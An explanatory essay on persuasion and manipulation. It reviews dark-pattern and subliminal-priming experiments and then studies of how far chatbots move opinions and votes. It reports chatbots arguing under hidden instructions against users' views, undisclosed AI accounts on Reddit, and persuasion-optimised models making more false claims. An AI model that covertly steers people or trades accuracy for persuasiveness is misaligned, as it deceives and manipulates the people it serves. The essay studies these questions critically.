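### Are shortcuts and feelings a failure of judgement?

Petty and Cacioppo's model doesn't support treating the central route as rational persuasion and the peripheral route as manipulation. They sorted their arguments into strong and weak by testing which ones produced favourable thoughts in people who considered them, so a "strong" argument can still be false. For example, a fraudster who convinces investors with well-made fake accounts is persuading them by the central route.

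Other psychologists doubt that there are two routes. Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson pointed out in 1999 that the arguments in these experiments were usually long and the cues short. In their view, an expert's endorsement and a detailed argument are both evidence, and people use whichever they have the energy to process. David Melnikoff and John Bargh raised a similar objection to dual-process theories in 2018, arguing that the supposed marks of automatic thinking, such as being unconscious, unintended and effortless, often occur separately. For example, an experienced driver changes gear on purpose but with hardly any effort.

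Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, can do as well as elaborate reasoning when information is limited. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), who study how companies exploit these shortcuts, partly agree. In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, they write that heuristics are often "sensible and valuable" when people must decide under uncertainty, though prone to predictable errors. A patient who trusts her clinic's advice without reading any vaccine trials is using a heuristic, and it is a good one as long as clinics are usually right.

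This reply places the problem with the sender rather than the reader. Scarcity and a fellow patient's experience are useful signals when they are real. Versions D and F fake such signals to exploit shortcuts that normally serve people well. Version A also benefits from the patient's trust in her clinic, but it does nothing to make that trust misplaced.

Reason and emotion aren't fully separate either. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions about money and work. He attributed this to the loss of emotional signals that normally steer people away from bad options. Psychologists still argue about his explanation, but few would now define good judgement as free of emotion.

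### Dark patterns in experiments

Dark patterns are a good test of these ideas because an experimenter can change the design of an offer without changing its terms. The best-known experiments are in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). After American adults answered a survey about privacy, the researchers claimed to have signed them up for a data protection and identity theft plan. It would be free for six months, after which they would get a monthly bill unless they opted out. The plan did not exist, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

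One group could accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern. Their first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and anyone who tried to refuse had to go through another screen and give a reason. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added pages about identity theft that made them wait for a countdown before moving on, and ended with a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

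| Condition | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The right-hand column corrects for people who quit the survey rather than struggle through the aggressive screens. Even with this correction, more than three times as many people accepted as in the plain condition. The aggressive design also left people in a worse mood, whereas the mild one more than doubled acceptance without this effect. The mild design is therefore more attractive to a company that wants sales without complaints, and harder to find for a regulator who waits for complaints.

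Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that people with less education were more susceptible to mild or moderate dark patterns. That would fit the idea that education helps people notice a tactic, but Zac and colleagues looked for the same effect in Britain and didn't find it. They were unsure how far the American participants had believed they would be billed, since the price of the plan made almost no difference to how many accepted. So they built a website for an invented investment product called BeanStocks, had 2,252 people review it, and then offered them the product with a minimum investment of £10. Anyone who accepted was taken to a payment page, where they had to choose an amount or cancel. The experiment ended before anyone entered card details.

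Some participants saw a plain offer. Others saw a greyed-out reject button, wording that shamed them for refusing, or an offer that took more effort to decline than to accept. These dark patterns raised acceptance overall, and the greyed-out button raised it most. Neither income nor education significantly changed their effect. Older people were slightly more susceptible to some of them, and general financial knowledge did not clearly protect people.

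The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because the experiments differed in country, product and design, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing there is none. Together they suggest that education may help against some tricks, but that manipulation is not a problem only for people with little schooling.

The payment page mattered more than people's education. Many people who had clicked "accept" backed out when they had to choose an amount, and the effects of the shaming and the tedious exit weakened. Dual-process theories would predict this, since a second step gives people a chance to reason more slowly. A patient who texts back "yes" in one tap gets no such chance, although she can still fail to turn up.

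There is also no fixed ranking of tricks by strength. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that varied the cookie banners they saw during their usual browsing. Hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual changes like the grey button had smaller ones. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner contained no dark pattern.

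### Did the design make people choose badly?

These experiments show that a design changed what people did, but a clear explanation can do that too. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been concluding that designs are manipulative because they are effective. They instead test whether a design makes people choose against their own stated preferences.

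They first asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much, in euros, they valued an entertainment service not selling their data. Each person then chose between a package with data protection and a cheaper one without it. The discount was always €2.50 less than the value the person had given. Someone who valued protection at €4 could save only €1.50 by giving it up, so by her own valuation she should have kept it. Participants earned more if their choice matched their earlier answer.

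Even with a neutral design, 38 per cent chose the wrong package. Dark patterns raised this to 47 per cent on average. The three patterns were hidden terms, an emotional pitch, and an image matched to how extroverted the person was. Hidden terms had the worst effect. A prompt that summarised the choice and asked people to confirm or change it didn't help. This is evidence against treating a yes to "Are you sure?" as proof of an informed choice. It also suggests that the BeanStocks payment page worked because it asked for money, not merely because it added a step.

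Time pressure raised the share of wrong choices to 45 per cent under the neutral design, and adding dark patterns raised it to 51 per cent. There were two packages to choose from, so choosing at random would be wrong half the time.

In a second experiment the researchers assigned the values themselves and paid people according to what they chose. Hiding the terms raised wrong choices from 36 to 79 per cent, far above the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. The same emotional design, with loaded words and a coloured button, raised wrong choices by 18 percentage points when it promoted the worse package and lowered them by 15 when it promoted the better one.

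Bogliacino and colleagues count this as a strength because their test can distinguish a harmful design from a helpful one. The test can do this only because it measures outcomes. The loaded words and the coloured button presumably influenced people in much the same way in both designs, so someone who objects to the process has as much reason to object to the helpful design as to the harmful one.

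The health service could run a similar test on version B. It could ask patients in summer whether they want a flu vaccine, then check in winter whether pre-booking led more of them to do what they had said they wanted. Version C would be harder to test because Maria's story may change how much a patient wants the vaccine, and the test only works if that preference stays the same.

### Subliminal influence

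A subliminal message is too brief or faint for people to be aware of it. It is the clearest case of influence that escapes scrutiny, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, name it. Its reputation comes largely from James Vicary, who claimed in 1957 that he had increased cola and popcorn sales by flashing messages on a cinema screen. He had made up the results. According to Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, they still influenced legislation in several states.

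Unseen stimuli can affect behaviour in a narrow sense. In the experiments that *Mechanisms of subliminal response priming* reviews, people press one of two keys when they see a target. An unseen image just before the target makes them faster if it calls for the same key and slower if it calls for the other one. Changing the speed of a key press is very different from making somebody buy a drink.

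There is limited evidence that hidden advertisements affect what people buy. *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* reported two experiments in which flashing the name Lipton Ice made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty. In *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, Smarandescu and Shimp (2015) tested whether such effects would occur in more realistic market conditions. They found an effect in thirsty people, but it disappeared under another of the conditions they tested. Huestegge's first experiment, with 230 people, showed some hints of an effect, but the second, with 146 people who were all made as thirsty as possible, showed none. In the two studies in *Warning*, telling people about the hidden advertisements weakened the effect, even when the warning came afterwards.

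At best, a subliminal message may tip someone who already wants a drink towards one brand. The dark patterns in the experiments above had far larger effects, though everything in them was visible on the screen. None of the six vaccine messages is subliminal either.

### What people themselves call manipulation

Researchers at Bath Spa University and the University of Bath asked 164 people in the UK to judge 40 techniques for influencing someone (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025, *Social Influence across conversational contexts*). Participants imagined a person trying to talk them into something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money or stealing from an employer. They rated each technique from 1 to 7, where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated how harmful it was, how well it would work on them, how much choice it left them and how hidden the speaker's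 intentions would be.

Giving logical reasons was rated the most persuasive technique, at 1.92, and threats the most coercive, at 6.60. Making someone feel guilty scored 4.49. When the researchers grouped the ratings statistically, they found two clusters, which they named persuasion and manipulative-coercion, but no separate cluster for manipulation. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to the first cluster and twelve to the second. The other ten, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, fell about equally into both.

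Participants rated friendliness, humour and personal disclosure as the techniques that best hide a speaker's intentions, but regarded all three as fairly harmless. They saw threats and peer pressure as harmful and obvious. These ratings contradicted the researchers' prediction that the worst techniques would be the least visible, which philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence would also expect.

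This weakens the hidden-influence account less than it seems to. The second cluster combines manipulation with coercion, and a threat has to be obvious to work. The scale also places manipulation halfway to coercion, so participants could not rate a technique such as a quiet lie as highly manipulative but not at all coercive.

The ratings also show that people can miss deception when they judge a technique by its name. Reminding someone of scarcity fell in the persuasion cluster, as did telling a story, pointing out similarities and disclosing something personal. By that standard, versions D and F would both count as persuasion, even though in F Sam is a bot that claims to go to the same clinic and share the reader's doubts. Participants were rating scarcity and friendliness in general, and nobody had told them that the shortage was invented or that the friend was a bot.

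Suspicious people did not seem to be better judges of persuasion techniques. Muir and colleagues compared the participants who most resent being influenced with those who resent it least. The first group rated techniques as more harmful, more effective and more hidden, by about the same amount for every type, from logical argument to outright pressure. For the persuasion knowledge model, this means that being wary of persuasion is different from being able to discern which kinds are harmful. A patient who distrusts every text from her clinic is safe from version D but also loses the benefit of version A.

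### Degrees and cut-offs

Psychology can identify conditions that make judgement worse, such as haste, hidden terms and faked signals, and can sometimes measure how much worse. Nearly all of these measurements come in degrees. The data from the first transaction test show no threshold between the neutral design and the worst condition at which manipulation begins. The standard can't be zero, because even the neutral design was far from zero.

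Drink-driving laws deal with the same kind of problem. Impairment rises gradually with the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood, and researchers can measure how it rises. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, while England kept 80. The two governments had weighed the same risk differently against the inconvenience of a stricter rule.

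Anyone who sets a limit for automated messages must similarly decide whether to protect the average reader or the most easily rattled one, and how many useful messages to lose in order to stop a harmful one. An experiment could show the health service that pre-booking leads three patients in a hundred to have a vaccine they would rather have skipped, and thirty to have one they wanted but would have forgotten. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and political question that a larger sample would not answer.

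## How far do automated messages move people, and by what means?

How strictly automated messages should be limited depends partly on how much they can influence people. Several large experiments have measured this since 2025, mostly with political opinions. In about ten minutes, a chatbot can shift willing listeners' stated opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. It is much less clear that it can do so outside a paid study.

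### A willing listener

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three of these projects. The largest, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

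Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, roughly 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles each talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, picked at random. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

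*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, analysing almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded were not told whether their partner was a human or a machine.

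The evidence so far concerns what people say. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from electoral reform to pig welfare. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed. The researchers told the models to hide their persuasive intent and debriefed participants afterwards.

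| Experiment | Outcome | Compared with | Effect straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average |
| Elections, US | Would vote for Harris; for Trump | A model arguing for the rival | 3.1 points (1.8 to 4.4); 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Elections, Canada | Would vote for Carney; for Poilievre | A model arguing for the rival | 8.4 points (5.1 to 11.8); 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
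| Elections, Poland | Would vote for Trzaskowski; for Nawrocki | A model arguing for the rival | 9.5 points (4.5 to 14.4); 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |
| Experts | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | A neutral chat | AI 13.9 points; elite debaters 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Petitions | Signed the petition | A neutral chat | 12.8 points in one study, 19.7 in another |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimate is. For the petitions, samples of this size give a margin of error of at most about three points either way. The election figures compare people who talked to chatbots backing opposing candidates, so each gap combines the effects of both chatbots. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot raised support for Harris by only 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised support for Trump by 1.4. Even so, Lin and colleagues report larger effects on candidate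 preference than video advertisements typically have.

The petitions and a test with real money are evidence that participants weren't merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. In the test, AI and the canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised about 21p more per person and the canvassers about 7p more.

The effects outlast the conversation, though they shrink. In the levers experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the contest with experts. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable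 from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the time the researchers offered people a new bonus.

A conversation is probably more persuasive than a single message. In the levers experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted opinion by 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction, but the levers experiments were far larger. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that single messages shifted attitudes even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban. Of the six vaccine messages, only version F, in which a chatbot called Sam poses as a patient, is designed to become a conversation.

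### Facts by the dozen

In the levers experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and so did "deep canvassing", a method canvassers developed for long, sympathetic conversations. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point.

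Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between the number of checkable claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is far less certain than its direction.

The contest with experts provides better evidence, because the researchers slowed the AI down. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Before a second round, 43 debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and they still finished 4.1 points behind. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims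 in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

Shorter, slower replies contain fewer claims, but they also give the reader more time to think of objections. The AI may therefore have been more persuasive than the humans partly because it left people no time to argue back. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this and pointed out that opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, whereas the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. That is some evidence against this explanation, though only indirect.

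It is also unclear why messages with more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. In either case, the reader could be reasoning well. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing the arguments themselves, which would be the peripheral route in Petty and Cacioppo's model. The experiments don't separate these explanations, although the difference matters a great deal to whether the messages count as manipulation under a process test.

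The election results are less uniform. When Lin and colleagues told the model in their Canadian experiment to avoid facts and evidence, support for Poilievre rose by 2.5 points during the conversation instead of 7.2. The same restriction made no significant difference to votes for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

Facts seem to matter much less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In the petition experiments, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies at changing opinions and the worst at collecting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Other strategies had the model ask for a series of increasingly specific commitments, get people to imagine regretting inaction, or help them plan when and how they would sign. The most successful strategy let the model combine all of these and added 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found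 no correlation between how far a strategy changed opinions and how many signatures it produced, but with only eight strategies, all of which worked, they could easily have missed a modest correlation.

They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Version B of the vaccine message, which gives a pre-booked appointment, is designed for people who already want the vaccine. It may help a patient who keeps putting off booking a lot, but do little for one who doubts the vaccine. The petition results can't confirm this, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a clinic.

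### More persuasive, less accurate

In the levers experiments, a language model with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. However, accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and about 12.5 points less accurate.

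Training for persuasion had a similar, smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In freely available models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The method made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, so a sender doesn't need a leading company's best system.

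The researchers then estimated that a sender who combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training could move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. Such conversations each contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (30 per cent) were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use made-up information, and it made slightly more false claims but was, if anything, less persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the levers and the election experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The errors seem to be a by-product of demanding more and more facts.

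Telling a model to be truthful doesn't reliably prevent this. In a commentary on the election experiments, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". But the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate successful past conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

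### Evidence nobody can check

Participants in that experiment could hardly examine the evidence in a conversation containing 37 factual claims. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and spending two minutes on each claim would take well over an hour. Participants could still reject the conclusion, but the exchange was less like rational persuasion than the number of claims makes it seem.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were barely more likely to feel their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as true ones were. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, writes that the ideal of yielding to the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. These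 conversations gave people information about only one position, and its reliability was unknown.

Accounts of manipulation disagree about such a case. If manipulation requires an attempt to trick someone, unintended errors don't qualify, though Jones and Bergen would still call them deception. Klenk's account fits the system that drafts 12 replies and sends the most effective one. The system would choose that reply whether it was true or false, which is close to what Klenk means by indifference to reasons.

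Suppose the health service turned version A into a chatbot and trained it to increase bookings. A patient who asked about side effects might receive thirty sentences about trials, hospital admissions and antibodies, several of them wrong. The reply would contain nothing like the invented shortage in version D, and she would probably feel well informed. It would pass a process test that checked only for threats, flattery and false urgency.

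Such a test therefore has to cover both accuracy and whether the reader had a realistic chance to check the claims. The health service could limit each reply to a few claims and link them to a source. It could also check the claims itself before the chatbot uses them, as patients already assume a clinic does. The second option seems more dependable, because people in these experiments were poor at noticing errors.

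### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, participants were paid to have a conversation on a subject the researchers had picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot service similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups.

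For one group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a private instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It was to do so only when a conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, money or taxes, in one or two sentences, and at most once per conversation. The participants had agreed that they might see persuasive material, but they didn't know about this instruction. Two other groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. One was a control group, and each person in the other had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

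The hidden campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The interval runs from just below zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to twice the estimate. The single open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (0.305 to 0.412), about ten times as much. In an imaginary referendum on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have moved about 1 per cent of voters (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation 21 per cent (16.9 to 24.9).

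The main obstacle was getting the message to people. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the hidden-campaign group never encountered the message, even though Velez and colleagues had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Other subjects would have been harder to raise, since abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 per cent.

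But it had little effect even on the people it reached. The estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136), less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Each hidden attempt contained a median of only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many of its arguments as people with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

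### Why the laboratory and the field differ

Timing explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some people had last heard the hidden argument weeks before they were measured. Among those with an opening in the final 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure, although these people were not a random group. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the levers experiments, it would still be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, so timing can't explain the whole gap.

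How far a message moves people also depends on how closely they read it. Paid participants read the replies and answer them, but someone who wants help with a budget may skim a remark about basic income. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether people would keep up long political conversations outside a survey.

A chatbot's message also has less competition in a laboratory. Participants answer the final question right after the conversation, whereas over eight weeks people read the news and talk to friends. Competition from other messages might also explain why the election effects were smaller in the US. By the autumn of 2024 most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, so ten more minutes could add little. This is only a guess, since the three countries differ in many other ways.

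Studies also differ from everyday use in how topics are chosen. Researchers tend to pick issues on which people can be persuaded. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for this reason, and would expect a smaller effect in a heated election. In the contest with experts, the debaters selected the issues they expected to argue best. In everyday use, the user chooses the topic, and people who bring up politics probably already have firm opinions.

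In a pilot study on the same service, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a similar private instruction to present social media favourably, then paid people to discuss social media with it. Compared with a balanced version, the slanted chatbot shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240), and by 0.101 three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently work when people are already discussing the subject it concerns, so the greater risk may be a biased answer to a question the user has asked.

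Hidden persuasion can also damage the reputation of a chatbot in daily use. People in the hidden-campaign group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

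None of these figures applies directly to the messages people actually receive. A campaign chatbot is closer to the laboratory conditions, because its first text is already about the election, but it converses only with voters who reply. A determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues by arguing more forcefully or training its model to persuade, but it would then be easier to catch, because the slant would have to appear in the replies.

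### Strong messages and manipulative ones

In this field experiment, the private instruction best fit the usual idea of manipulation, since it was secret and worked against each person's existing opinion. Under the hidden-influence account, it was at least an attempt at manipulation, but its effect was so small that an outcome test would barely detect it. The open conversation had ten times the effect, and the people who had it could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

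A large effect shows that a message works, but judging whether it is manipulative also requires knowing how it works. This is why Google DeepMind's researchers measure a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its success. The open conversation could still have been manipulative, since its facts may have been wrong, but the size of its effect is not evidence that it was. A patient who learns that the injected flu vaccine contains no live virus may have good reason to change her mind completely.

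Small effects can matter when a campaign reaches many people. Changing one vote in a hundred could decide a close election, and a company with millions of users could reach far more people than any team of canvassers. That reach makes a weak hidden campaign more harmful in total, and more worth preventing, but it doesn't make any single message more manipulative.

The health service should therefore not choose between its six versions by counting bookings. Version A might get the most bookings because many patients didn't know the vaccine was free. Version D might bring in nobody, because patients have heard too many shops claim to be running out, but the clinic would still have tried to frighten them with a shortage it had made up.

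## Does disclosure make the influence legitimate?

Version E of the health service's vaccine message plays on an anxiety the software has inferred. The service might try to repair it by adding a line: "We chose these words because your questions to our symptom checker suggested that you worry about illness." The patient would then know how the service had picked her message. Lawmakers like this kind of remedy, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Whether disclosure helps depends on what the sender discloses and what was wrong with the original message.

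### Four things a sender can disclose

A sender can reveal that a machine is writing, who is behind it, what they want, and which technique or data they are using, but may easily reveal only some of these. When Shen and colleagues tested chatbots with hidden aims, they told participants they would be talking to an AI, but not what it was meant to make them believe. A campaign can sign every text with the candidate's name without mentioning that it used software to work out which issue would upset each voter.

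Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence, so for them the technique and the data are the most important things to disclose. A patient can know that software wrote version E without knowing that it targets her anxiety. Carroll and colleagues define manipulation in terms of a covert incentive to change someone, so the aim is also relevant.

For Noggle, disclosure helps only if it corrects the mistake that the message relies on. In version F, the patient mistakenly believes that Sam is a fellow patient, so admitting that Sam is a chatbot is enough. In version D, the patient mistakenly believes that the clinic has a shortage. She could still believe this after learning that a machine wrote the text, that the clinic sent it and that the clinic wants her vaccinated.

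Under Sunstein's definition, any disclosure helps if it makes people stop and think. Disclosure matters much less under the pressure account, since Janice knew exactly what her father was doing when he made her feel guilty about New York. It matters even less under Klenk's account, where a company that adds a label because labels raise sales is as indifferent to reasons as it was before.

### Nudges that announce themselves

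The best-known test of disclosure predates chatbots. In 2015 George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce, David Hagmann and Sachin Rajpal asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, the document that tells doctors how to treat someone too ill to speak. The form had comfort care already selected for some people and treatment to prolong life for others. The researchers explained the default to one group before they chose, and to another group afterwards, who could then choose again. The defaults still influenced people's choices.

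Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found a similar result in 2018 in a laboratory experiment with real money, where they set a default amount for participants to give towards cutting carbon emissions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both did not noticeably weaken its effect. Yavor Paunov, Michaela Wänke and Tobias Vogel reported in 2019 that explaining a default can make people more likely to go along with it.

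Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016) suggest that disclosed defaults keep working because people don't know how to correct for them. In their experiments, disclosure made a default seem fairer without making it much weaker. Asking people to state their own preferences before choosing did weaken it.

These results suggest that version B would lose few bookings if it added, "We book appointments in advance because more people come when we do." We can infer little from them about the other versions. A default still works when people know about it, because the form stays filled in, but an invented shortage stops working once the clinic admits inventing it.

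### Labels on AI-written text

Under most laws, the label would disclose only that a machine wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. The three groups read the same texts.

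The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.1 points (−1.7 to 2.0), so even at the lower end of the interval it removed less than a fifth of the effect. People noticed the label and most learned something from it, since 95 per cent of those who saw it believed it, while only 31 per cent of the unlabelled group thought that an AI had written the message. Older people were an exception, as the messages moved them about three points less when labelled as AI-written than when labelled as human-written.

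The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more credible, and messages labeled only "AI-generated" might persuade less. Gallegos and colleagues also had the model write in an evidence-based style, and they expect labels to reduce persuasion more when messages are personal and sound human. A label could therefore weaken version C, with its story about Maria, more than version A.

Earlier studies had often found a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people liked vaccine messages written by GPT-3 less when the label named an AI instead of a health authority. But people may like a message less and still be persuaded by it, so testing whether a label protects anyone requires measuring persuasion.

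Telling people they are talking to an AI can even make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in arguing with something whose opinion they couldn't change. If so, a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI, as the law requires, may meet less resistance than one that pretends to be a person.

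Labels can also mislead readers about accuracy. The Debrief reported on an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. Labelling might therefore reduce trust in a clinic's accurate text and increase trust in a fraudster's false one.

### What honesty costs the sender

Labels may have little effect on persuasion and still have serious drawbacks. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign meant to inform or to persuade, and whether a human or a chatbot would conduct the conversation. The table gives the effect of each change on a seven-point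 scale. An asterisk marks estimates statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Persuading, not informing (US / UK) | Chatbot, not human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | 0.02* / −0.03* |
| Feels like a threat to freedom | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.19 / 0.27 |
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Would avoid future campaign contact | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.50 |
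| Thinks worse of the organisation | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

People disliked the chatbot and the persuasion about equally, but they saw the persuasive aim as a far greater threat to their freedom. That threat is closer to what worries people about manipulation, which suggests that a law requiring senders to disclose only the use of a machine leaves out the more important fact. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the two penalties to make each other worse, but they didn't, and in the UK several of the combined effects were smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

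Nobody in this study received a message, so the figures measure attitudes to an encounter that was only described. They still show why a sender might keep quiet, since a campaign that admits to using a chatbot loses goodwill it could have kept for as long as nobody found out.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum forbids undisclosed AI. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and anyone whose argument changes the poster's mind receives a "delta".

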